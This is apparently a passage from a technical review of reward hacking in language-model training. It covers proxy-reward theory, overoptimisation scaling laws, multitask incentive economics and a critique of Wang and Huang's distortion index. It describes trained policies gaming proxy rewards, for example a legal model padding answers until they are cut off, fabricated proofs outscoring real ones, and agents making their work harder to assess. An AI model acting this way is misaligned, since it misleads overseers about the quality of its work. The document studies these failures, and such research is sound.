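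Skalse and colleagues show, however, that for any finite set of policies that don't all behave identically, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. For example, the repaired summariser would be safe if the policy had to write the same summary every time.

The theorem shows that a bad pair of policies exists, but training may never come near it. For example, with the padded score at 1.9 and β = 0.2, the tilted policy writes the concise summary 94% of the time and its average u rises to 1.91. The definition also counts behaviour with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which optimisation is unlikely to find. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge both points and suggest that later definitions should weight each pair of policies by the chance of encountering it.

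### What a correlation guarantees

Laidlaw and colleagues assume that u and r have correlation ρ under the reference policy, which is a weaker condition than agreement on every policy. They use ρ to work out how much u is guaranteed to improve if the policy stays close enough to the reference.

Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy, and write them as U and R. Consider the part of R that U doesn't account for, R − ρU. Under the reference policy its average is 0 and its variance is 1 − ρ². Under a new policy p its average is the sum over outputs of

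[p(y) − p₀(y)] × [R(y) − ρU(y)]

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits such a sum to the square root of (1 − ρ²) × χ². Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the sum of [p(y) − p₀(y)]²/p₀(y), which is another measure of how far p has moved from p₀. Rearranging gives

gain in U ≥ (1/ρ) × [gain in R − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)]

The right-hand side depends on u only through its correlation with r on ordinary outputs. For the toy summariser at β = 1, χ² is 0.94 and the bound guarantees that u rises by at least 0.45; it actually rises by 0.56. At β = 0.2, χ² is 16.8 and the bound guarantees only that u falls by no more than 0.35; it actually falls by 0.34.

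A worse proxy gives a weaker guarantee despite the factor 1/ρ, because a low ρ also enlarges the term under the square root. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the guaranteed gain is at most √χ² multiplied by (1 − √(1 − ρ²))/ρ, which is 0.27 for a correlation of 0.5 and 0.63 for a correlation of 0.9. For any ρ between 0 and 1, there are also cases where some policy is better by both rewards but the bound never rises above zero. The bound is therefore more useful for avoiding harm than for guaranteeing improvement.

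It suggests penalising √χ² instead of KL. KL averages the logarithm of the ratio p/p₀ over the policy's outputs, while χ² averages the ratio itself, minus 1, so χ² penalises moving probability onto very rare outputs far more heavily. In the heavy-tailed example above, raising the threshold from 10,000 to a million cuts the KL to a seventieth but increases χ² from about a million to about 100 million. With the √χ² penalty, the policy can no longer gain an enormous reward while incurring only a tiny penalty, provided the learned reward has a finite variance under the reference policy.

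Laidlaw and colleagues' second change, for agents that act over many steps, is to compare how often each policy visits each combination of state and action, instead of comparing the actions chosen in each state. In a simulator of insulin treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step chooses almost the same actions as the original, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two comparisons are equivalent.

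The experiments trained policies in five environments where the proxy reward r and the true reward u were correlated at the start. In traffic control, for example, r rewarded higher average speed and u rewarded shorter commutes. The policy trained without a penalty learned to block motorway on-ramps so that traffic already on the motorway could move faster. In the RLHF environment, a large reward model stood in for u and a smaller one supplied r. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

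| Environment | Starting policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, every policy ended up worse than it began. The usual KL penalty prevented this in all five environments but produced almost no improvement in two. The χ² penalty did best where small changes in action add up over time. Its advantage in RLHF (0.13) is smaller than the spread between runs with the KL penalty (0.27), so this is weak evidence for changing ordinary chatbot training. The results also overstate how well every penalty would work in practice, because each figure uses the penalty strength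 that gave the highest true reward, and developers who can't observe that reward couldn't choose the strength this way.

### Overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of the rise and fall, using OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of u. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked the scores the gold model gave those policies.

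Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain in gold reward followed

best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to each reward model. The team chose these formulas because they fitted, not from theory, and the second can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. But the best-of-n formula passed a real test. Gao and colleagues settled on it using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

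In the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. In the reinforcement learning formula, it peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and falls to zero at 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the KL. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL to get the same improvement, so a given KL, such as 10 nats, isn't comparable across the two methods.

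For reinforcement learning, a could be held constant across reward model sizes, while b changed smoothly with size. Larger reward models gave better gold scores. More data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher gold score. The two policies' gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL.

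The KL penalty didn't improve the trade-off. Runs with different β values reached the same gold reward at the same KL, and the penalty only made them stop earlier. This fits the theory fairly well, since β sets the point along the path of tilted policies but doesn't correct r. Gao and colleagues warned that the result might depend on their training settings.

Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements to measure quality and found that the reinforcement learning formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL and quality but didn't remove the overoptimisation, and may have made it worse.

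Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, u is normally distributed over answers with standard deviation σ, the reward model learns from M comparisons, and a share q of all answers suits any given prompt. No policy within K nats of the reference can then gain more than

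σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2qM)})

The limit set by K follows from the same algebra as the optimum. No policy can achieve more than β log Z against a reward, so replacing r with u shows that the gain in u is at most βK + σ²/(2β) for every β. This bound is tightest at β = σ/√(2K), where it equals σ√(2K). The limit set by the data arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, about 2qM of which suit the prompt, and the policy can't do better than pick the best of those.

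If 1% of answers suit a prompt and there are 100,000 comparisons, a policy can gain at most 3.9 standard deviations, and increasing KL beyond about 7.6 nats can't raise that limit. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it only to 4.5. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing the KL budget with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula explained 97–99% of the variation in the gains. It levels off where Gao and colleagues' curves turn down, so it is a guide to how much a policy can gain but doesn't describe the damage from optimising further.

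The downturn isn't inevitable. Reddy M and Karmakar had a learned scorer pick from n candidate programs, all short and written in a language of six instructions, and ran the programs to measure their true scores. The true score of the chosen program peaked at around n = 512 and then fell to 0.10 at n = 2,048, only slightly above the 0.08 of a program picked at random. Picking by true score reached 0.83. In a second test, with about 10 billion possible programs, the true score levelled off and didn't fall up to the largest n they tried.

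They also trained a language model against a frozen learned reward using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which reinforces the answers that score above average among several attempts at the same prompt. The learned reward rose while the reward from running the code fell by 90%. Refitting the reward model during training, which a later section examines, preserved much more of the reward from running the code.

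### When the true reward stays flat

The legal-reasoning experiment in *Better Call Reward* used a frozen, hand-written reward that gave points for citations, legal jargon and length, with weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3, regardless of whether the answer was correct. The policy was Qwen3-8B, trained with GRPO at β = 0.02 on yes-or-no questions from 16 legal tasks. The proxy reward rose steadily while the true reward stayed near zero, as described in the first section.

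The true reward stayed nearly flat even though the policy's behaviour changed a lot. On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 7% because the share of responses with a properly stated answer fell from 90% to 11%. The true reward was +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, so not answering scored the same as guessing does on average. The original model averaged about 0.10, with 50% right and 40% wrong, and the trained model averaged about 0.04 by hardly answering.

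Over the second half of training, the model's responses averaged 250 tokens, just under the limit of 256. The proxy rewarded longer responses up to about 308 words, which is more than fits into 256 tokens. The model was prompted to put its answer last, so a response that reached the limit was cut off before the answer.

The paper describes refusing to commit as the optimal response to this reward, which assumes that a response can earn as much without an answer as with one. But the experiment, a single training run, can't distinguish a learned habit of not committing from responses being cut off before they reached an answer. Running the trained model with a higher length limit would settle this. When the trained model did answer, it was right 66% of the time, up from 56%, but it gave only about 35 answers, so this is weak evidence that it kept its legal ability.

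The correlation between the proxy and the true reward stayed close to zero throughout training, so by the covariance identity one would expect the true reward to stay flat. A small bonus for correct answers wouldn't have made short answers worthwhile. A bare "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1 on the proxy, while responses late in training averaged about 1.0, so the bonus would have had to exceed 2 before a short correct answer could compete.

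## Effort drawn towards what is measured

The legal-reasoning policy used its limited tokens on whatever earned points and usually stated no answer. Similarly, a bonus for one part of a job can draw an employee's limited time away from the rest.

### Bonuses for part of a job

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents, who preferred a fixed salary, expected them to neglect their pupils' curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test.

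In the model, the two kinds of teaching can compete for the teacher's effort. Let V₁ be the value of one more unit of basic-skills teaching and V₂ the value of one more unit of teaching pupils to think, which no test measures. Let δ be the amount of the second that the teacher gives up for each extra unit of the first. If the test is accurate, the best bonus per unit of basic-skills teaching is

V₁ − δ × V₂

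The best bonus is the value of the extra teaching minus the value of the teaching it displaces. With V₁ = 3, V₂ = 2 and δ = 0.5, the best bonus is 2. If δ rises to 1.5, it is zero, although basic skills are still worth teaching. If teaching one skill makes the other easier to teach, δ is negative and the bonus should be higher than V₁.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that the best bonus can be exactly zero. A homeowner wants a builder to finish on time, which is easy to check, and to attend to detail, which isn't. Without any attention to detail, the job is worthless. The builder doesn't mind working up to a certain number of hours and, for a fixed fee, will divide them between the two as the homeowner asks. Any bonus for punctuality makes an hour spent on punctuality pay more than an hour spent on detail, so the builder stops attending to detail altogether. The result holds even for a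 builder who is indifferent to risk, but it assumes that an hour is equally tiring whatever the builder spends it on.

One remedy is to give the easily measured tasks to a worker with strong incentives and the others to a different worker with weak incentives. Holmstrom and Milgrom think the theory also explains why fast-food franchisees keep at least 90% of each extra dollar of sales, whereas managers of similar company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus. Franchisees own the long-run value of the business, so they have a reason to protect it that a manager on commission would lack.

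### The angle between the measure and the goal

*Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) shows that pay based on anything other than the employer's objective will generally distort effort, even if the employee doesn't mind risk. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes a performance measure by its distortion and its risk. *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001) works through a simple two-task version.

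The worker chooses efforts a₁ and a₂. On average they are worth f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ to the employer, and they raise the performance measure by g₁a₁ + g₂a₂. The worker receives a salary plus b times the measure, and effort costs the worker ½a₁² + ½a₂². A little more a₁ earns the worker b × g₁ per unit and costs a₁ per unit, so the worker stops at a₁ = b × g₁, and likewise at a₂ = b × g₂. Changing b therefore changes how hard the worker works, but not how they divide their effort between the tasks.

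The total surplus is the value produced minus the cost of the effort:

b × (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) − ½b² × (g₁² + g₂²)

This is largest at

b = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) / (g₁² + g₂²) = (‖f‖/‖g‖) × cos θ

where ‖f‖ and ‖g‖ are the lengths of the vectors (f₁, f₂) and (g₁, g₂), and θ is the angle between them. Putting this bonus back into the surplus gives ½‖f‖² × cos² θ. An employer who could choose the efforts directly would get ½‖f‖², so the distorted measure achieves a share cos² θ of the ideal. The cosine appears twice because misdirected effort produces only cos θ times as much value, which in turn makes it worthwhile to buy only cos θ times as much effort.

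For example, suppose only a₁ is useful but the measure counts both efforts equally. The angle is 45 degrees, the best bonus is 0.5, and the surplus is 0.25 instead of the ideal 0.5. At a bonus of 1, which would be best if the measure were accurate, the worker supplies one unit of each effort. The output is worth 1 and the effort costs 1, so the surplus is zero.

Lowering β affects a policy much as raising the bonus affects this worker. Suppose the reference policy's answers vary normally and independently along two qualities, each with variance 1, and that u and r weight those qualities by f and g. Shifting the average answer by (a₁, a₂) adds ½a₁² + ½a₂² to the KL divergence, the same formula as the worker's cost, and the best shift is g/β. Here cos θ is the correlation between u and r, and it scales the gain in u just as it did for best-of-n sampling. The worker's effort is a real cost,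 so too large a bonus reduces the surplus. The KL penalty is only a safeguard, and in this linear case lowering β never reduces u while θ is below 90 degrees.

A performance measure can correlate with what an organisation values without being aligned with it, and Gibbons credits Baker with clearing up the confusion between the two. A division's accounting earnings and the company's share price may rise and fall together because both follow the business cycle, but paying managers for earnings would still encourage them to neglect the long-term work that the share price reflects. A reward model can have the same flaw. Its scores may track quality over a mixed set of prompts because easy prompts get good answers and high scores. But a policy can't choose its prompts, so this correlation doesn't show how training will change its answers.

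Gibbons describes how Sears abolished commissions in its car-repair shops in 1992 after mechanics misled customers into paying for unnecessary repairs. He also cites a windscreen-fitting company where paying per windscreen raised output, since the job was narrow and easy to monitor. *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (2004) examined bonus contracts for managers of car dealerships. The firms seemed to base the main bonus on the measure with the best combination of low risk, low distortion and resistance to manipulation, and to use other measures to rebalance the managers' incentives. This is evidence that employers act as the theory recommends, but the study did not directly measure where the managers' effort went.

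### The same model for an AI agent

Wang and Huang apply the multitask model to an AI agent and the system that evaluates it. They begin with four axioms, which they think no alignment researcher should be able to deny:

1. The quality of an output has at least two dimensions, such as accuracy and tone. Call their number N.
2. The evaluation reduces these N dimensions to a smaller number, K.
3. The agent's allocation of effort responds to the evaluation.
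4. The agent has a finite budget of effort to divide among the qualities.

A fifth axiom, about tools, matters only for their claims about agents that use them, which the next section covers.

The designers' objective is u = Σ wᵢqᵢ, where qᵢ is the level of quality i and wᵢ is its weight. Each quality rises with the effort spent on it, with diminishing returns. The agent behaves as if it were maximising the same kind of sum under different weights, which Wang and Huang call effective weights:

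measured quality: λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ

unmeasured quality: (1 − λ)wᵢ

Here rᵢ is the weight the evaluation gives quality i, which must be positive for every measured quality. λ lies between 0 and 1 and is the share of the agent's behaviour that the evaluation drives. The rest comes from the designers' own objective, which the agent has absorbed. Wang and Huang claim only that an agent's behaviour fits this description, not that the agent literally performs the maximisation.

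For a language model, effort is computation, such as the tokens it uses to check a fact or format a table. An answer with a fabricated proof can therefore score higher than one with a real proof, even if the reward model gives both proofs the same credit. If the real proof takes 800 of the 1,000 available tokens and the fabricated one takes 300, the fabricated one leaves 500 more tokens for explanations and headings that the reward model does credit, so the tilt favours the answer with the fabricated proof.

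### Why unmeasured qualities lose out

Wang and Huang's Proposition 1 states that the agent puts too little effort into every unmeasured quality and that u ends up below its best possible value. The distortion index D, the ratio of the agent's weight to the designers', makes the proof short:

measured quality: D = λ(rᵢ/wᵢ) + (1 − λ)

unmeasured quality: D = 1 − λ

Because rᵢ is positive, every measured quality has a higher D than every unmeasured one.

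At the ideal allocation, moving a little effort from one quality to another gains nothing. The designers' weight times the extra quality from one more unit of effort must therefore be the same number, μ, for every quality. The same holds for the agent's chosen allocation, with the effective weights and a different number, μ*. These numbers are the budget multipliers, which give the value of one more unit of budget. Dividing one condition by the other gives, for each quality,

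(return on effort at the chosen level) / (return on effort at the ideal level) = (μ*/μ) / D

Because returns diminish, the left side is below 1 exactly when the agent puts in more than the ideal effort, which happens exactly when D is greater than μ*/μ. This threshold is the same for every quality.

Suppose some unmeasured quality received at least its ideal effort. The threshold would then be no higher than 1 − λ. Every measured quality would be above the threshold and receive more than its ideal effort, and every unmeasured quality would receive at least its ideal effort. The total would exceed the budget, which is impossible, so every unmeasured quality receives less than its ideal effort. Since only the ideal allocation achieves the highest u, the agent's allocation achieves a lower u.

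This argument holds only if the ideal allocation and the agent's both include some effort on every quality. Wang and Huang can guarantee this by assuming that the first small amount of effort on any quality is extremely productive. They also extend the proposition to cases without this assumption, where it can fail. Suppose two qualities have weights 10 and 0.1, each quality equals log(1 + effort), and the budget is 1. The designers would ideally put the whole budget into the first quality. If the evaluation measures only that quality, the agent does the same, and there is no distortion.

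### A worked case

Wang and Huang illustrate their index with sycophancy and excessive length, which they interpret as qualities that the evaluation overweights. They don't give numbers, but a made-up example can supply them. A coding assistant divides 100 units of effort among correctness, presentation and maintainability. Each quality equals the square root of the effort put into it, and λ = 0.5. The evaluation underweights correctness, overweights presentation and gives maintainability no weight.

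| | Correctness | Presentation | Maintainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers' weight | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Evaluation's weight | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Effective weight | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| D | 0.83 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Ideal effort | 64.3 | 7.1 | 28.6 |
| Chosen effort | 65.8 | 23.7 | 10.5 |

With square-root production, the best effort on each quality is proportional to the square of its weight. The squares of the designers' weights are 9, 1 and 4, so the ideal allocation divides effort in those proportions. The chosen allocation follows the squares of the effective weights instead, which lowers u from 37.4 to 35.7.

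The angle between the designers' weights and the effective weights is 17.5 degrees, and its cosine is the ratio of the two values, 0.954. Under square-root production the squares of the qualities add up to the budget, so the agent chooses the direction of a quality vector whose length is fixed. The geometry is the same as in Gibbons's example, but the cosine appears only once because the total effort is fixed. The loss grows quickly with λ, from 1% at λ = 0.25 to 5% at 0.5 and 12% at 0.75, and approaches 24% as λ approaches 1.

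Wang and Huang's Corollary 1 also predicts that, when all qualities respond to effort in the same way, the agent puts more effort into a quality with a higher D. The coding assistant is a counterexample, since presentation has nearly twice the D of correctness but gets about a third of the effort. The proof correctly shows that effort rises with the effective weight, but then assumes that D ranks qualities in the same order as the effective weight does, which in general requires the designers to weight every quality equally.

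The corollary also sets the threshold between too little effort and too much at D = 1. Correctness has a D of 0.83, so by that rule it should get less than its ideal effort, but it gets slightly more. The correct threshold is the ratio of the budget multipliers, which is 0.82 here. The assistant withdraws 18 units of effort from maintainability and moves most of them to presentation, but 1.5 go to correctness.

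The error can also go the other way. Suppose the designers give each of the three qualities a weight of 1 and the evaluation gives them 4, 2 and 0. The second quality has a D of 1.5, but the threshold in this case is 1.71. It gets 25.7 units of effort instead of the ideal 33.3 because the first quality attracts even more.

A threshold of 1 also makes the answer depend on units. In the coding example, suppose we double all the evaluation's weights and reduce λ from 0.5 to one third. The effective weights keep the same proportions, so the assistant behaves as before, but the D of correctness rises from 0.83 to 1.11, crossing the threshold. We could not tell from the assistant's behaviour which number was right. The corrected threshold also rises, from 0.82 to 1.10, so D is above it in both cases.

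The index is still useful once corrected. With square-root production, the ratio of chosen to ideal effort is the square of D divided by the threshold, which is 1.02 for correctness, 3.3 for presentation and 0.37 for maintainability. D therefore ranks the qualities by this ratio, though not by how much effort they receive. More generally, as long as the agent puts some effort into every quality and the values of D differ, the quality with the highest D gets too much effort and the one with the lowest gets too little.

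### Is distortion inevitable?

Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking is unavoidable under any finite evaluation. But their proof assumes more than Axiom 2, which requires only that the evaluation reduce N qualities to fewer numbers. The formula for effective weights also assumes that the evaluation picks out K of the qualities and gives the others no weight.

An evaluation can combine the qualities into fewer scores without ignoring any of them. Suppose the coding assistant receives a single score equal to 3 × correctness + presentation + 2 × maintainability. This satisfies all four axioms, with N = 3 and K = 1. The score uses the same weights as the designers, so mixing the two sets of weights in any proportion gives the same weights again. The assistant therefore chooses the ideal allocation, and u is 37.4 for every value of λ.

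Measuring every quality can also be worse than leaving one out. If the evaluation reports all three qualities but gives them weights of 1, 3 and 2, the effective weights at λ = 0.5 are all 2. The assistant then splits its effort equally, and u falls to 34.6, below the 35.7 it achieved when the evaluation ignored maintainability. The loss depends on the angle between the designers' weights and the effective weights, and that angle can be large even when there are many measurements, or zero when there is only one.

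Wang and Huang argue that a single overall score can't cover everything, because it gives the agent only one direction in which to improve and leaves all the others uncontrolled. But u is also a single number, and if the score and u increase in the same direction, small steps that leave the score unchanged also leave u unchanged. Combining the qualities into one score hides which of them is weak, which makes faults harder to diagnose and might slow learning, but it doesn't move the agent's best allocation away from the ideal.

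Wang and Huang are probably right that real evaluations always omit something. They regard complete coverage as possible in formal verification, where a program can be mathematically proved correct, but as unrealistic for general tasks. They also point out that developers who patch one form of reward hacking tend to find another that exploits a quality nobody was monitoring. To give a score exactly the right weights, developers would have to know u well enough to write it down, and then they wouldn't need a learned reward.

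Sometimes no choice of weights can elicit the desired output. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) builds on a model by Kleinberg and Raghavan in which the reward depends only on coarse features of the output and never falls when every feature increases. Some outputs are then impossible to elicit with any reward. Suppose the only feature is the number of claims in a report, and the agent can produce either two unchecked claims or one checked claim with the same effort. Every such reward favours the unchecked claims. The paper shows that combining the outputs of several copies of a model, each with its own reward, can sometimes achieve what a single copy can't. This resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to divide tasks between workers.

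Some distortion may be unavoidable in practice, but it need not be large. In the square-root model, an angle of 10 degrees loses 1.5% of the achievable value and an angle of 30 degrees loses 13%. Effort spent on a measured quality can also improve an unmeasured one. Wang and Huang acknowledge, for example, that careful reasoning might improve both accuracy and coherence. Holmstrom and Milgrom's δ is negative when this happens, and they recommend a larger bonus in that case.

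More seriously, the model leaves out the benefits of evaluation. If all the evaluation's weights shrink towards zero, the effective weights approach (1 − λ) times the designers' weights. These have the right proportions, so the agent approaches ideal behaviour with almost no reward. The homeowner's fixed fee worked for a similar reason, because the builder was willing to do the job properly without a bonus. But a language model has not absorbed the developers' objective before training, and Stiennon and colleagues found that light optimisation improved their summaries. Proposition 1 compares a trained agent with a perfect one, so developers can't use it to judge whether a given amount of training will do more good than harm.

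### Predicting distortion before deployment

Wang and Huang propose using the index to find a system's weak points before release. Developers would list the qualities that matter for the task, estimate the designers' weights by asking experts or users, and measure the weight the reward model gives each quality. They would then compute D for each quality and rank the qualities by it. A quality with a high D is at risk of getting too much effort, and one with a low D too little. The developers would monitor the qualities at both extremes more closely or adjust the reward model.

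For any λ, D rises with the evaluation's weight divided by the designers' weight, so this simpler ratio ranks the qualities in the same order and avoids the problem of units. But the ratio alone doesn't determine whether qualities in the middle get too much or too little effort, because that can depend on λ. The coding assistant puts 66.5 units of effort into correctness at λ = 0.25 but only 60.4 at λ = 0.75, compared with an ideal of 64.3.

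Measuring how much weight a reward model gives each quality of an answer is harder than Wang and Huang suggest. They propose automatic differentiation, which computes how a network's output changes with each of its inputs, but a reward model's inputs are tokens, not qualities such as accuracy. Developers would have to change one quality of an answer while holding the others fixed and measure how the score changes, as Fein and colleagues did when they padded correct answers without making them wrong. Wang and Huang recommend perturbation experiments of this kind, but only for models whose internals are inaccessible.

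Results from *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), an open-source library for studying the internals of reward models, give another reason to prefer direct interventions. For two models with 8 billion parameters, Nadaf compared each component's linear contribution to the score with the change in score after swapping that component's activity between a preferred and a rejected answer. The average rank correlation was −0.26 for one model and −0.03 for the other, so components with large linear contributions did not tend to have large causal effects. This is only indirect evidence against using gradients to estimate the weights, because the tests concerned parts of the network rather than qualities of the answer.

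The library also includes a "distortion index" that it credits to Wang and Huang, but its formula differs from theirs. The library's formula estimates how well a set of test probes covers each quality and reports the shortfall. A quality that nobody measures therefore has a high index in the library and a low one in Wang and Huang's paper. For the coding assistant, the library's index would flag maintainability but could miss presentation, which the evaluation covers well and over-rewards. Predicting sycophancy or padding requires detecting qualities that are over-rewarded, so the library's index is not a substitute for the paper's.

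Wang and Huang also advise developers to improve coverage together with internalisation, the agent's absorption of the designers' objective. They call the two complements, meaning each makes the other more valuable, but their inequality implies the opposite. In the coding example, adding a weight of 2 for maintainability to the evaluation raises u by 3.1 if λ = 0.75, but by only 0.2 if λ = 0.25. Better coverage helps most when the agent has absorbed little of the designers' objective, so the two are substitutes. A developer with a limited budget may do well to concentrate on whichever is cheaper.

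Nobody appears to have tested the procedure. Wang and Huang leave experiments to future work, and the experiments Nadaf lists don't include the library's version of the index. Wang and Huang cite sycophancy and length biases as support, but these were already well known, so explaining them is a weak test. A better test could use the reward models with opposite length biases that Fein and colleagues found. Researchers would first estimate the weights, then train the same policy against each reward model and check whether answers grew longer in one case and shorter in the other. They would also need to measure some quality that neither model rewards, since the distinctive prediction is that it will get worse in both cases.

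## Whether distortion grows with tools and capability

Wang and Huang argue that distortion gets worse when an agent has more tools and when it is more capable. They present the first claim as a theorem and the second as a conjecture. The coding assistant had three qualities to balance and a fixed budget of effort. An agent that can also search the web, run code and send email has many more things to get right, and a more capable agent can do more in total.

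### Why coverage might fall as agents gain tools

Wang and Huang's fifth axiom counts the qualities that matter for an agent with T tools. There are at least

T + α × T(T − 1)/2

where T(T − 1)/2 is the number of pairs of tools and α is the share of those pairs that interact. Each tool adds at least one quality, which is whether the agent uses it correctly. Each interacting pair adds another, such as whether the agent copies the right part of a search result into an email.

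If every pair of tools interacts, an agent with 5 tools has 5 + 10 = 15 qualities, and an agent with 50 has 50 + 1,225 = 1,275. With one check per tool, developers would cover 33% of the qualities in the first case and 4% in the second. Proposition 2 generalises this. If each check uses at least some fixed amount of the evaluation budget, and the budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the covered share tends to zero as tools are added. Wang and Huang expect budgets to fall behind because connecting a fiftieth tool takes no more work than connecting a fifth, but testing it against the others means 49 combinations instead of four.

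The algebra is right, but it assumes that α stays the same as the number of tools grows. Wang and Huang rule out α = 0, since there would be no point in combining tools that never interact, but they don't rule out an α that shrinks as tools are added. If each tool interacts with only four others, 5 tools have 15 qualities and 50 tools have 150, so one check per tool covers a third of the qualities in both cases.

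The work of checking may also grow more slowly than the number of pairs. A test task that needs five tools exercises ten pairs at once, so developers could cover every pair with roughly a tenth as many tasks as pairs. These tasks don't need a separate score for every pair, because one score with the right weights causes no distortion, as in the coding assistant example.

### Does lower coverage mean more distortion?

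The last part of Proposition 2 states that an agent with enough tools will be more distorted than a system with any given level of coverage, however low. Wang and Huang justify this by citing Proposition 1 for the claim that distortion rises as coverage falls. But Proposition 1 compares the agent with the ideal at a single level of coverage and doesn't compare distortion between levels.

A simple case shows that the step can fail. Suppose the designers give every quality a weight of 1, the evaluation gives every measured quality a weight of 1, λ is 0.5, and each quality is the square root of the effort put into it. The agent's effective weights are then 1 for measured qualities and 0.5 for the rest. If the evaluation measures a share k of the qualities, the agent achieves this share of the best possible u:

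(1 + k) / √(1 + 3k)

The first column of losses in the table uses this formula. In the second column, the evaluation's total weight stays the same as coverage falls, so each quality it still measures gets more weight. In the third, the agent cares only about the measured qualities.

| Share of qualities measured | Loss of u, fixed weight per measured quality | Loss of u, fixed total weight | Loss of u, agent ignores unmeasured qualities |
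|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 5% |
| 33% | 5.7% | 18% | 42% |
| 10% | 3.5% | 45% | 68% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 80% | 90% |

With a fixed weight per measured quality, the loss is greatest when the evaluation measures a third of the qualities, and it shrinks towards zero as coverage falls further. At 90% coverage, each unmeasured quality gets only 27% of its ideal effort because the rest shifts to the measured ones. At 1% coverage, it gets 97%, because the evaluation has almost no influence and the agent falls back on the weights it has absorbed from its designers, which the model assumes to be correct. With the fixed weight, the agent with 5 tools loses 5.7% of the achievable u, while the agent with 50 tools loses only 1.7%.

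Wang and Huang also write that the severity of hacking grows without bound. In this example, the absolute shortfall in u grows with the number of tools, from 0.22 with 5 tools to 0.61 with 50 when the effort budget is 1, but it levels off at about 0.71.

The second column supports Wang and Huang's conclusion, and it's probably the better reading of their model, because λ is supposed to be the share of the agent's behaviour that the evaluation drives. With a fixed weight per quality and 1% coverage, the evaluation supplies only 1% of the agent's total weight, even though λ is 0.5. Holding the total fixed keeps the evaluation's contribution at half. The agent then puts 99% of its effort into the 1% of qualities that the evaluation measures.

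The third column matters because the agent may have learned nothing about the new qualities. A model trained to write accurate answers hasn't necessarily learned to check whether an email address from one tool is safe to use in another.

All the columns give every quality equal weight. Suppose instead that the 50 qualities of individual tools each have a weight of 1, while the 1,225 pairwise qualities each have a weight of 0.05. An agent that attends only to the individual tools, in the right proportions, loses 2.9% of the achievable u despite 4% coverage. Developers who check the most important qualities first can therefore let coverage fall substantially with little harm.

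So the claim that tools increase distortion depends on where the evaluation puts its weight as coverage falls, whether the agent's absorbed objective extends to new combinations of tools, and how much those combinations matter. Nadaf's reward-model library doesn't account for these factors. It multiplies each quality's predicted distortion index by a factor that grows with the number of tools, about 2.7 for 5 tools and 44 for 50, and caps the result at 1. With 50 tools, any quality whose original index is above 0.023 gets the maximum.

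### Coverage and internalisation

The same calculations are relevant to Corollary 2, which concerns two ways to reduce distortion. One is to measure more qualities, and the other is to get the agent to absorb more of the designers' objective (a lower λ). As the previous section explained, Wang and Huang describe these as complements, but their inequality implies that they are substitutes. Wang and Huang give an intuition for the inequality but no proof, and it doesn't always hold.

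At λ = 0.5, the inequality reverses below about 26% coverage if each measured quality has a fixed weight, and below about 11% if the total weight is fixed. In the fixed-total case, raising coverage from 50% to 60% recovers 5.3% of the achievable u when λ is 0.75 but only 1.0% when λ is 0.25, so raising coverage and lowering λ are substitutes in that range. Raising coverage from 1% to 2% recovers 5.4% when λ is 0.75 and 12.3% when λ is 0.25, so there the two are complements. Wang and Huang's advice to work on both together may therefore suit agents with very low coverage, where their inequality is false.

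With a fixed weight per quality, small improvements in coverage can make the outcome worse. An agent with 1% coverage loses 0.5% of the achievable u, but measuring another 9% of the qualities raises the loss to 3.5%.

### When an agent can weaken its evaluation

So far the agent has taken the evaluation as given, which Wang and Huang call the Goodhart regime. In their Campbell regime, named after the social scientist Donald Campbell, the agent also spends effort making its work harder to assess, which reduces the number of qualities the evaluation covers. They have in mind outputs too intricate to check, not an agent that rewrites the evaluator's code.

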